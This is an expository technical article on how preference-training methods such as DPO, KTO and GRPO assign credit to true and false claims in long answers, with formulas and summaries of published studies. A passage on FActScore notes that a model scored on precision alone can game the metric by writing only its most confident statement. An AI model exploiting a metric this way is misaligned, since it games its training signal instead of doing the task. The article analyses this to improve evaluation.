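# Sentence-level and claim-level credit assignment in factuality preference training

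## How preference training scores answers that mix true and false claims

Large language models write long answers in which most statements may be true and a few false. Developers try to reduce the false ones partly through preference training. They collect judgements about which answers are better and adjust the model's weights to make those answers more probable. When "better" means "more accurate", this is called factuality preference training. Credit assignment means deciding which parts of an answer the training signal should strengthen or weaken. The simplest method uses a response-level label, which is one score or preference for the whole answer that applies equally to all its words. Finer methods apply the signal to single sentences, claims or words.

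In this field, accuracy can mean factuality, which is agreement with the world, or faithfulness, which is agreement with source passages that the model receives with the question, such as a company's annual report. The training methods are much the same for both.

### From an answer to a score

A biography can have thirty correct dates and one wrong one, so a single label of true or false doesn't fit it. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) therefore breaks answers into atomic facts, more commonly called claims, which are short statements that each convey one piece of information and can be checked on their own. Sentences are too coarse a unit because many contain both true and false claims. In biographies written by the 2023 version of ChatGPT, Min and colleagues counted 4.4 facts per sentence, and 40% of sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supports with facts that it does not.

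Checking usually takes three steps. A language model first lists the claims in the answer, ideally rewriting each so that it makes sense alone ("she" becomes "Marie Curie"). A search then fetches evidence for each claim, from Wikipedia in FActScore and from Google in later systems. Finally, a language model judges whether the evidence supports the claim. An automatic system that does this is called a verifier, and it replaces expensive human labour. Min and colleagues paid freelancers about $4 to check one generated biography, and their automatic version estimated a model's overall score with an error below 2%.

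The verdict is always relative to the evidence. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, a metric that extracts only claims which one could plausibly prove true or false, had people label 320 claims against search results. The results supported 55% of them and contradicted only nine claims. All the rest were inconclusive, often because no search result mentioned some part of the claim. Song and colleagues then merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into one category, "unsupported", so a low score on their metric reflects unproved statements as well as false ones. (Verifiers also make plain mistakes, which matter more once their verdicts become training labels.)

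If an answer contains $T$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, its factual precision is

$$P = \frac{S}{T}.$$

FActScore scores an answer by the fraction of its claims that are supported, and every claim counts the same, whether it concerns a Nobel Prize or a middle name. It then averages these scores over the prompts that a model answers, leaving out those it declines.

Take two short biographies of the physicist Marie Curie, written so that each sentence holds one claim:

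| Sentence | Chosen biography | Verdict | Rejected biography | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | true | Marie Curie was born in Kraków. | false |
| 2 | She and her husband Pierre discovered radium. | true | She discovered uranium. | false |
| 3 | She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. | true | She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. | true |
| 4 | She died in Paris. | false | She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921. | false |

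(Curie died in a sanatorium in the French Alps. Uranium had been known since 1789.) The chosen biography has a precision of 0.75 and the rejected one 0.25. But Huang and Chen (2024) point out in *FACTALIGN* that a model scored on precision alone can do very well by writing only the statement it is most confident of. A biography that stopped after "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" would have a precision of 1.

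The usual remedy adds a measure of recall. It sets a target of $K$ supported claims, gives full marks for reaching it, and combines the two numbers in a harmonic mean:

$$R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K},$$

with $F_1@K = 0$ when $S = 0$. For $K = 4$ the chosen biography scores 0.75, the rejected one 0.25, and the one-sentence biography falls to 0.4.

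The formula doesn't fix $K$, and papers choose it differently. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that all the tested models produced in a given domain. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs the same metric with GPT-5 as the verifier, uses the median number of supported claims instead. Huang and Chen use $K = 100$, and their formula counts all claims in the numerator of recall, not just the supported ones. With $K = 4$, this would raise the rejected Curie biography's score from 0.25 to 0.4, because its three false sentences would count towards recall. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reproduced five training methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* and found that the choice of recall target changed the scores more than any of the methods did. F1@K figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

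### Training on pairs of answers

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Training on such pairs involves two copies of the model. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the copy whose weights $\theta$ change during training. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally the model as it stood when preference training began. For any text $y$, the log-ratio

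$$r_\theta(x, y) = \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

is positive if training has made the text more probable and negative if it has made it less so.

The most common objective for pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from an older two-stage procedure, which first fits a reward model to people's preferences and then trains the policy to earn high reward without drifting far from the reference model. They showed that the optimal policy $\pi_r$ for a reward $r$ satisfies

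$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The standard statistical model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers. $Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels, so log-ratios can stand in for rewards and the separate reward model becomes unnecessary. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from the pairs:

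$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\,\Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the log-ratio of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over that set, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalises drift from the reference model. The loss falls as $\Delta$ increases. Each training step pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down, and the push is largest for pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round.

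Nowhere in this loss is there a term for a sentence. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, make the consequence explicit by writing out the log-ratio of an answer with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_N$:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})},$$

where $s_{<i}$ stands for the sentences before $s_i$. DPO depends on the total for each answer and on nothing else. In the Curie pair, the objective rewards a higher probability for "She died in Paris" just as it does for "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", and it rewards a lower probability for the true sentence about the 1903 prize. Whether a model trained this way really ends up favouring the false sentence is a separate, empirical matter.

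### The response-level recipe

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, were among the first to combine claim-level checking with DPO, in a method called FactTune. They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama model write ten short biographies of each of 296 people, scored each biography by its share of supported claims, and formed every possible pair of biographies of the same person with unequal scores, up to 45 per person. The higher-scoring biography in each pair became the chosen answer. They did the same for questions about medical conditions, with six answers per question. The trained models' factual error rate was 58% lower on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions than that of Llama-2-chat, Meta's chat model of the same size.

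Tian and colleagues also tried a variant without outside evidence. They turned each claim into a question, sampled the model's response 20 times, and used the share of the most common response as the claim's confidence score. Both variants score each claim before training starts, but they average the scores into one number per answer, and DPO then uses only which answer in a pair scored higher.

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) extended the method from biographies to general instructions. It first used a language model to identify the instructions that call for facts. For those, it sampled several answers, computed the share of correct facts in each, and used the answer with the highest share as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected. It discarded pairs whose answers differed too much in how well they followed the instruction, so that factuality and helpfulness would not conflict.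 On Llama-2 70B, this raised the FActScore on biographies by 5.6 points over ordinary alignment, with a 51.2% win rate on instruction following.

A pilot experiment by Lin and colleagues with the 7B model shows why both answers in a pair normally come from the model being trained. They gave a copy of the model access to retrieved documents, which raised the FActScore of its biographies from 39.1 to 55.4, and used these better biographies as the chosen answers. Training on these pairs lowered the model's score to 23.5, whereas training on pairs drawn entirely from its own samples raised it to 41.6. Their explanation is that the retrieved biographies contained facts the model did not know, so training taught it to produce unfamiliar details in general. Labels on whole answers taught the wrong thing even though the chosen answers were more accurate and the labels were presumably right most of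 the time.

Later work measures finer credit assignment against a baseline that samples several answers, ranks them by precision and trains on the best and worst. This baseline is less reliable than the early papers suggest. When Amatya and colleagues rebuilt FLAME at its original size, they reproduced the factuality gain, but the win rate on instruction following was 37.7% instead of 51.2%. They also trained FLAME and four other factuality methods on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that none significantly improved overall results compared with the model before this training.

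### Objectives without pairs

Kahneman-Tversky optimization, or KTO, does away with pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train on single texts with the label "desirable" or "undesirable". With $r_\theta(x,y)$ again standing for the log-ratio, their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\right], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable.} \end{cases}$$

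The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable examples count, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own outputs. A desirable text lowers the loss only when its log-ratio rises above that average. The two kinds of example need not be equally common. In one experiment, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable texts, and KTO still outperformed DPO. This flexibility makes KTO convenient for sentences, which seldom come with a natural alternative to compare them against.

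DPO and KTO usually learn from a fixed collection of texts. In reinforcement learning the policy writes new answers throughout training, and a reward model or verifier scores them. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced, maximises an objective that *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) restates for language models:

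$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{PPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right].$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ compares the probability of token $t$ (a word or piece of a word) under the current policy with its probability under the version that generated the answer. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio further than $\epsilon$ from 1 in a single update. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ is the signed weight that determines whether the token becomes more or less probable. PPO estimates it with a value model, a second network that predicts the remaining reward at each point in the answer. Every token can therefore have its own advantage, but the reward often arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every earlier one.

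Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, drops the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that proposed it, samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, scores each with a reward $R_i$, and compares every answer with its group:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

The right-hand side does not contain $t$, so all tokens of an answer get the same advantage. This advantage enters a clipped objective like PPO's. Suppose a group consists of the two Curie biographies and two others in which half the claims are true, and the reward is precision. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.18. Every token of the better biography, including "Paris", has an advantage of about +1.41, and every token of the worse one, including "1903", has an advantage of about −1.41.

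### How small the errors can be

A single label on a whole answer does more harm when only a small part of the answer is false. In a pilot study reported in *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how large that part is by running Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on FinLLM-Eval, a set of financial questions to be answered from numerical evidence. On average, 2.77% of the tokens in an answer were hallucinated, and the median was 1.87%. Yet when they sampled answers in groups of eight, 94.7% of the groups contained at least one answer with a hallucination. Groups in which at least five answers contained hallucinations accounted for 76.6% of all hallucinations.

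An error rate of 2.77% in a 300-token answer is about eight wrong tokens. A pass-or-fail reward for the whole answer gives it the same score as an answer that is wrong throughout. If the resulting GRPO advantage is negative, training penalizes the other 292 tokens as much as the eight wrong ones. Scoring answers by their share of correct claims would rank them more fairly, but all the tokens in an answer would still share one score.

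The 2.77% figure is a token-level rate of faithfulness errors, made by a model that had the correct numbers in its input. Counting claims instead of tokens would give a higher rate when one wrong number makes a long statement false. Models writing from memory can make many more errors. In the human evaluation by Min and colleagues, about 35% of the relevant claims in ChatGPT's biographies lacked support, and claims late in a biography lacked support more often than early ones.

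## Does response-level DPO already single out the false sentences?

Finer credit costs money because a person or a verifier has to check every sentence. The expense is worthwhile only if DPO cannot learn which parts of an answer are false from whole-answer labels. DPO seems bad at this on a single training pair but better over many pairs, and the improvement depends largely on how often the same fact comes up.

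### One training step on one pair

For a single pair the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, with $\Delta$ again the gap between the two log-ratios. Splitting both into sentences and differentiating gives the direction in which a training step moves the weights:

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N_w} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s^w_i \mid x, s^w_{<i}) \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{N_l} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s^l_j \mid x, s^l_{<j})\right].$$

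The chosen answer has $N_w$ sentences $s^w_i$, and the rejected answer has $N_l$ sentences $s^l_j$. The DPO update multiplies the gradient of each chosen sentence's log-probability by $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ and that of each rejected sentence by $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. Here $\Delta$ is the log-ratio of policy to reference probability for the chosen answer minus the same log-ratio for the rejected answer. The reference model contributes no gradient because its weights never change. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.012 when $\beta\Delta$ reaches 2, and it falls equally for every sentence in the pair.

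Tokens with the same coefficient can still change in probability by different amounts. The gradient is large for tokens the model assigned a low probability and close to zero for tokens it assigned a probability near one, so a date's probability usually changes more than that of the "in" before it. But the gradient's size depends on the assigned probability, not on whether the date is correct, so a wrong date can get as large a gradient as a right one.

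A push goes the wrong way when it raises a false sentence or lowers a true one. If $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the precisions of the chosen and rejected answers, counted in sentences, the chosen answer contributes $N_w(1-p_w)$ wrong pushes and the rejected one $N_l\,p_l$. For answers of equal length, the share of sentences that DPO pushes the wrong way is therefore

$$W = \frac{(1-p_w) + p_l}{2} = \frac{1-(p_w-p_l)}{2}.$$

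| Chosen precision | Rejected precision | False sentences raised | True sentences lowered | Total pushed the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 (Curie pair) | 0.25 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 2.5% | 42.5% | 45% |

The share of pushes that go the wrong way depends only on the gap in precision between the two answers, not on how accurate they are overall. If a model rarely makes mistakes, its best and worst answers have similar precision, so nearly half of the pushes go the wrong way. Almost all of these make true sentences in the rejected answer less likely.

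$W$ also depends on how a developer forms pairs. Gu and colleagues pair only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question, which makes the gap as wide as the samples allow. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses every possible pair of biographies of the same person except ties, so its roughly 2,700 pairs per model must include many with a narrow gap.

Most of a false sentence can also be correct. In "She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921", only the year is wrong. In *DEEPO* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images and video, two annotators marked the wrong tokens in 600 failed answers. The wrong tokens made up 6.4% of all tokens on one benchmark and 7.1% on the other. The method under study nearly doubled the weight per wrong token, but about 88% of the total weight still fell on correct tokens.

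### Why DPO might sort this out anyway

Some of DPO's inventors have made the strongest case for it. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat writing as a series of decisions, one per token, and suppose that each token earns its own reward $r_t$. People see only whole answers and prefer the one with the higher total. The policy $\pi^*$ that is optimal for these rewards then satisfies

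$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid c_t)} = r_t + V^*_{t+1} - V^*_t,$$

where $c_t$ stands for the prompt and the text before token $t$, and $V^*_t$ is the value of that text: roughly, the reward that the best continuation can still expect, after the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Summed over an answer, the values cancel in a chain and leave $\sum_t r_t - V^*_1$. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between the two answers, just as $Z(x)$ did in the original derivation of DPO.

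The DPO loss can therefore represent any assignment of rewards to tokens. If people's preferences came from adding up the true statements and subtracting the false ones, one policy that minimises the loss would have log-ratios that credit each token correctly. This is a bit like working out the price of milk from supermarket receipts that list the items but show only the total price, which may be possible with a few hundred different receipts but not with one.

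Rafailov and colleagues also tested this by training Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then planted two errors in a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the offer from 38k to 250k and the "entry level" position to a "management" one. When they coloured each token by its log-ratio, the planted errors stood out and the other tokens barely changed. The second error stood out even though it followed the first.

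This is encouraging, but the evidence is a few coloured examples without a count, and the researchers called for a larger study. The post was also in the prompt, so the model could compare the summary with its source. A model that writes a biography from memory has no source to check against, and its errors tend to be more plausible than a 250k offer for someone who had asked for 38k to 45k.

Averaging over many pairs is a second reason to expect response-level DPO to single out false sentences. A true sentence slightly raises the precision of its answer, so it should appear in chosen answers more often than in rejected ones. Suppose every answer has ten sentences, each independently true with probability one half, and the pairs are random answers with unequal scores. A true sentence then appears in the chosen answer 61% of the time, and a false one 39% of the time. DPO will often push a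 sentence's probability in the wrong direction on a single pair, but if the sentence recurs across many pairs, the average push is in the right direction.

When both answers begin with the same words, those words have the same probability in both, so their gradients also cancel exactly. In the Curie pair, "Marie Curie was born in" cancels, and the first contrast is between "Warsaw" and "Kraków". After that, the prefixes differ and nothing cancels exactly, although the gradients of similar sentences in similar contexts will partly offset each other. Answers sampled independently tend to diverge early, so some methods deliberately build pairs with a long shared prefix.

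A similar argument comes from reinforcement learning. Let $r_i$ be the reward for sentence $i$, for example +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false, and let the answer's reward be the sum. The basic policy gradient multiplies the gradient of every sentence by the whole sum. Rewards for earlier sentences are already settled when the model writes sentence $j$, so their contribution averages out to zero, and

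$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i r_i\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \Big(\sum_i r_i\Big) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \Big(\sum_{i \ge j} r_i\Big) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})\Big].$$

Both right-hand sides have the same average, so a whole-answer score is unbiased: over enough samples it moves the model towards higher reward. The finer version has less variance, which means that it needs fewer samples to get there. With ten independent and equally variable sentences, a sentence's own reward accounts for only a tenth of the variance of the total, and the other nine tenths are noise as far as that sentence is concerned. (Clipping and the division by the standard deviation in GRPO make its gradient only approximately unbiased. DPO trains on fixed pairs, so the proof does not cover it directly.)

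Finer-grained credit does not automatically lower variance, though. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) agree in *S2T-RLHF* that one score per answer gives noisy gradients, but they warn that splitting a noisy preference into token rewards can amplify the noise. They recommend dividing the preference among sentences first. Their warning applies to credit that an algorithm guesses from the answer's overall score. A verifier that checks each sentence against evidence adds information that the overall score lacks, but it also introduces its own errors.

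Response-level DPO improves factuality, so wrong pushes on this scale evidently do not stop a model from learning. In the ablation by Gu and colleagues, ordinary DPO raised the share of correct sentences from 49% to 68%, and masking raised it further to 78%.

### Facts that come up only once

Averaging only helps with claims that recur across the training set, and most facts in a biography don't. In the ten-sentence example above, a claim that occurs in a single pair gets pushed in the wrong direction 39% of the time. It would have to occur in nearly 60 independent pairs to have a 95% chance of a net push in the right direction. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" might turn up that often if a developer samples many answers about her, but the birthplace of a minor league footballer probably won't.

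Forming more pairs from the same answers does not help much. With ten biographies per person, as in FactTune, each biography is in up to nine pairs. Suppose a false claim appears only in the third-best biography. DPO raises the claim's probability in seven pairs and lowers it in two. These pairs are not independent evidence about the claim, because the biography's total score decides all of them.

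A model could still learn something more general than single facts, such as avoiding precise dates when its confidence in them is low. Almost every pair contains this lesson, so its signal remains after averaging over many pairs. This may explain how DPO improves answers about people and topics that were not in the training data. It would not help the model choose the correct date from two it has only partly memorized.

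Yuan and colleagues suspect that models learn too little about individual facts from whole-paragraph labels. They trained models on biographies with five preference methods, including DPO and KTO, and tested them on other kinds of question. On those questions, performance either rose slightly or fell by as much as 8.47%. They then counted how often the trained model chose a token that the original model had not ranked as highly. Such tokens were roughly three times as common in biographies as in answers on other topics, so training had changed the model's behaviour much less on those topics. This fits their explanation, but the same pattern could appear if the model had only learned a safer style for biographies.

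### When the chosen answer becomes less likely too

DPO does not guarantee that the text it "pushes up" becomes more probable. Its loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, and that difference can grow while both log-ratios fall. For example, if the log-probability of the chosen answer drops from −40 to −45 and that of the rejected answer drops from −42 to −60, the gap widens from 2 to 15 and the loss decreases.

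In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement, where the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls during training even as the loss falls. Other answers must then become more likely. They call the displacement benign if those answers are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

They reproduced it with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. Most of this was harmless because the probability went to variants like "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing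 unsafe requests, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

The cause, in their analysis, is that the two answers look too similar to the model. They measure this with the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). If $h^+$ is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the chosen answer and $h^-$ the sum over the rejected one, then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle h^+, h^- \rangle - \lVert h^+ \rVert^2.$$

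Higher scores mean more similar answers and more displacement. Removing the highest-scoring pairs from the refusal data prevented the damage.

None of these experiments used factual pairs, but the same mechanism could affect them. Two biographies of the same person from the same model share much of their wording, and "born in Warsaw" and "born in Kraków" are also close in meaning. Training against "Kraków" could lower the probability of "Warsaw" too and raise that of "Vienna". Finer labels don't fix this by themselves, because two responses that differ in a single claim are even more similar.

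For factuality training there is also a simple identity that Rafailov and colleagues use. If answers come from the reference model, as they do in the standard recipe, their average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

which is zero before training and negative afterwards. Across all the answers that the old model would have written, the average therefore has to fall. Chosen answers can still gain, but only if the others lose more. In practice both often fall, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same drop on test data that the model had not trained on.

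A drop in log-probability spread across a whole answer does not necessarily make the model less accurate, because whether it writes "Warsaw" depends on how likely that word is compared with the alternatives at that point. But because of the drop, a positive sign in the gradient does not reliably predict whether a sentence will be more likely by the end of training.

### Do the log-ratios find errors?

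The proof that DPO can represent the right credit does not show that training will produce it. The loss depends only on the total for each answer. A model can reach the same total by raising the probability of every true sentence a little, or by raising that of the opening phrase a lot and leaving the factual sentences unchanged. Credit can also go to anything that correlates with accuracy in the training pairs, such as a cautious tone.

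Models trained on general preferences show signs of this. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compared DPO-trained versions of Mistral-7B with their reference model, token by token. Most probabilities fell slightly, while a small share of tokens changed a lot. On average, DPO most lowered the probability of the token that marks the end of an answer, which states no fact. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) coloured the tokens of an example pair, much as Rafailov and colleagues had done, and came to the opposite conclusion, that DPO is limited in giving precise credit to tokens, though two conflicting illustrations are weak evidence either way.

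The best available measurement comes from mathematics. The ProcessBench benchmark asks a system to find the first wrong step in a worked solution, or to recognise that there is none. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B with DPO and used its log-ratios to score the steps in these solutions. This method reached an average F1 of 27.8 out of 100. A related method, which fits the summed log-ratio to right-or-wrong labels instead of to pairs, reached 25.4.

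The paper's own method reached 39.1, also without any step labels. It trains the model to predict after every token whether the solution will end up correct, then scores each step by how much that prediction changes across it. So whole-answer labels contain more information about where errors are than DPO extracts. Reinforcement learning with the new step scores also gave higher average accuracy, 16.3% compared with 14.0% using DPO's scores.

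This model is very small, and DPO probably looks better on maths than it would on biography. One wrong step usually spoils the final answer, so each error has a large effect on the label. One wrong date among thirty claims lowers a biography's precision by about three points, and may not change which biography wins. Biography may be easier in another respect, because a wrong birthplace is wrong regardless of the other claims, while errors in a proof depend on each other in complicated ways.

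Gao and colleagues also point to earlier analyses, including *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), which suggest that log-ratio rewards rely on superficial wording and perform poorly when the wording changes. Ranking whole answers well does not show that a model's token scores are reliable. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model that ranked pairs less accurately than a DPO model but produced a better policy when researchers trained with its token scores.

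*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) partly defends DPO. Earlier work had noticed large log-ratios on punctuation and line breaks. Zhao, Wang and Wu followed the log-ratios through training and found that the ranking of tokens keeps changing and settles only gradually, which suggested to them that the noise belongs to early training and is not a built-in limit. The log-ratios are also noisier where the reference model is uncertain. Their method multiplies each token's log-ratio by a weight that a small network computes from the log-ratio and the reference model's uncertainty, and updates throughout training. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, from 41.7% to 47.2% with one set of preference labels, but the score on MT-Bench, a second test, fell from 8.0 to 7.4.

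The log-ratios therefore carry some useful information. But even if the weights stabilize during training, they may not favor the right tokens. Their correlation with the final checkpoint's weights keeps rising, but it has to, because the last checkpoint correlates perfectly with itself. In a separate run, the top fifth of tokens early in training overlapped by 33.6% with the top fifth at the end, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Zhao and colleagues did not check any of these tokens against marked errors.

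### Counting right and wrong pushes

The closest study to a direct count on factual text concerns GRPO. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions from retrieved passages. They sampled eight answers per question from four untrained base models (two Qwen3.5 and two Llama 3) on four question sets. An automatic checker decided which sentences the passages support, and each answer's reward was the share of its sentences that were supported. GRPO raises the probability of every sentence in an answer whose reward is above its group's average, and lowers the probability of every sentence in an answer whose reward is below it.

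Each sentence falls into one of four kinds. A sentence is copied if at least half of its words lie in five-word matches with the passages. The model wrote the rest itself. One of these sentences is vacuous if the question alone supports it ("The song was released"). Otherwise, it is grounded if the passages support it and unsupported if they don't.

| Kind of sentence | Number | Raised | Lowered | Not moved | Raised, as a share of those moved |
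|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 72,765 | 50.1% | 16.3% | 33.6% | 75.5% |
| Copied | 38,106 | 36.3% | 14.1% | 49.6% | 72.0% |
| Vacuous | 21,344 | 40.9% | 28.7% | 30.5% | 58.8% |
| Unsupported, self-written | 18,011 | 19.7% | 75.7% | 4.6% | 20.7% |

Sentences do not move when their answer's reward equals the group average, which happens a lot when all eight answers are fully supported.

Pham and colleagues use the first two rows, where GRPO raises copied sentences almost as often as grounded ones, to argue for a method that credits only what the model writes itself. Comparing the first row with the last is more informative about truth and falsehood, and the result is more favorable to whole-answer scores. The answer-level signal raised three quarters of the grounded sentences it moved and only a fifth of the unsupported ones. Just under 24% of the moved sentences of these two kinds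 went in the wrong direction, close to the 25% in the Curie pair.

Two features of the experiment make this result look better than it would for long biographies. First, many of the answers are short. The larger Llama model averaged about 24 words on one of the question sets, so a single unsupported sentence could pull the whole answer's reward well below its group's average. Second, the same checker supplied both the reward and the verdicts used in the count, so the count cannot detect sentences that were pushed in the wrong direction because the checker made a mistake.

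A second analysis by Pham and colleagues avoids that overlap. They compared the advantage assigned to each of 21,970 self-written, non-vacuous sentences from two of the models with the verdict of a different checker. The correlation was 0.07 when the advantage was computed for the whole answer and 0.21 when it was computed for each sentence separately. The sentence-level correlation is three times as high but still low, and the checkers clearly disagree about many sentences.

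Like GRPO, DPO gives every sentence of an answer the same coefficient, whose sign depends on how that answer compares with others to the same prompt. DPO must therefore also push some sentences the wrong way, though the rate will differ. DPO on the best and worst of eight answers would probably push fewer sentences the wrong way than GRPO, because the gaps between answers would be wider than in GRPO, which also trains on the answers in the middle. DPO on all possible pairs could do worse. GRPO can also undo an early mistake because it samples new answers during training, whereas DPO usually trains on the same pairs throughout.

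More importantly, the count covers only the signs of the pushes, and only for untrained models, so it cannot show whether the wrong pushes averaged out during training. The size of a push also matters. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) redistributed GRPO's shared advantage among the tokens of an answer without changing its sign. On general preferences this beat plain GRPO in all four settings, even though every token that GRPO would have pushed the wrong way was still pushed that way.

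Pham and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3.5-9B, with DPO, preferring answers with more supported sentences. According to a checker not used in training, the share of its self-written sentences that were supported rose from 82.5% to 91.0%. The share of copied text also rose, from 38.8% to 53.4%. It still rose to 44.9% when both answers in every pair contained almost equal amounts of copying, so the labels did not favour copying in itself. DPO apparently did assign credit within the answers, but to closeness to the source, which goes with being supported, rather than to truth itself.

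### Errors that lead to other errors

The obvious alternative is to reward or penalise each sentence only for its own verdict. This removes the noise from the other sentences, but it also biases the gradient estimate. In the policy gradient above, the correct coefficient for sentence $j$ was $\sum_{i \ge j} r_i$, its own reward plus the rewards of all later sentences, and this alternative keeps only $r_j$.

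Suppose the rejected biography had continued from "She discovered uranium" to "She named it after the planet Uranus". The second error follows from the first, so preventing the first would have prevented both, but sentence-only credit penalises them equally. The problem is worse when a true sentence leads to false ones. "Several of her students also became well-known chemists" commits the model to naming them, and a model that does not know their names may make some up. Sentence-only credit still rewards that sentence because it is true.

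In principle, whole-answer training can reduce the credit a token gets for making later errors more likely, even if the token is true. This is because the optimal log-ratio in the derivation by Rafailov and colleagues includes the change in value, $V^*_{t+1} - V^*_t$.

The same problem occurs when training models on mathematics. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes wrong solutions that earn high step scores because each step looks coherent locally. Its method subtracts the average step score of the wrong solutions in a group, so the step scores only rank those solutions against each other and give them no net encouragement as a group.

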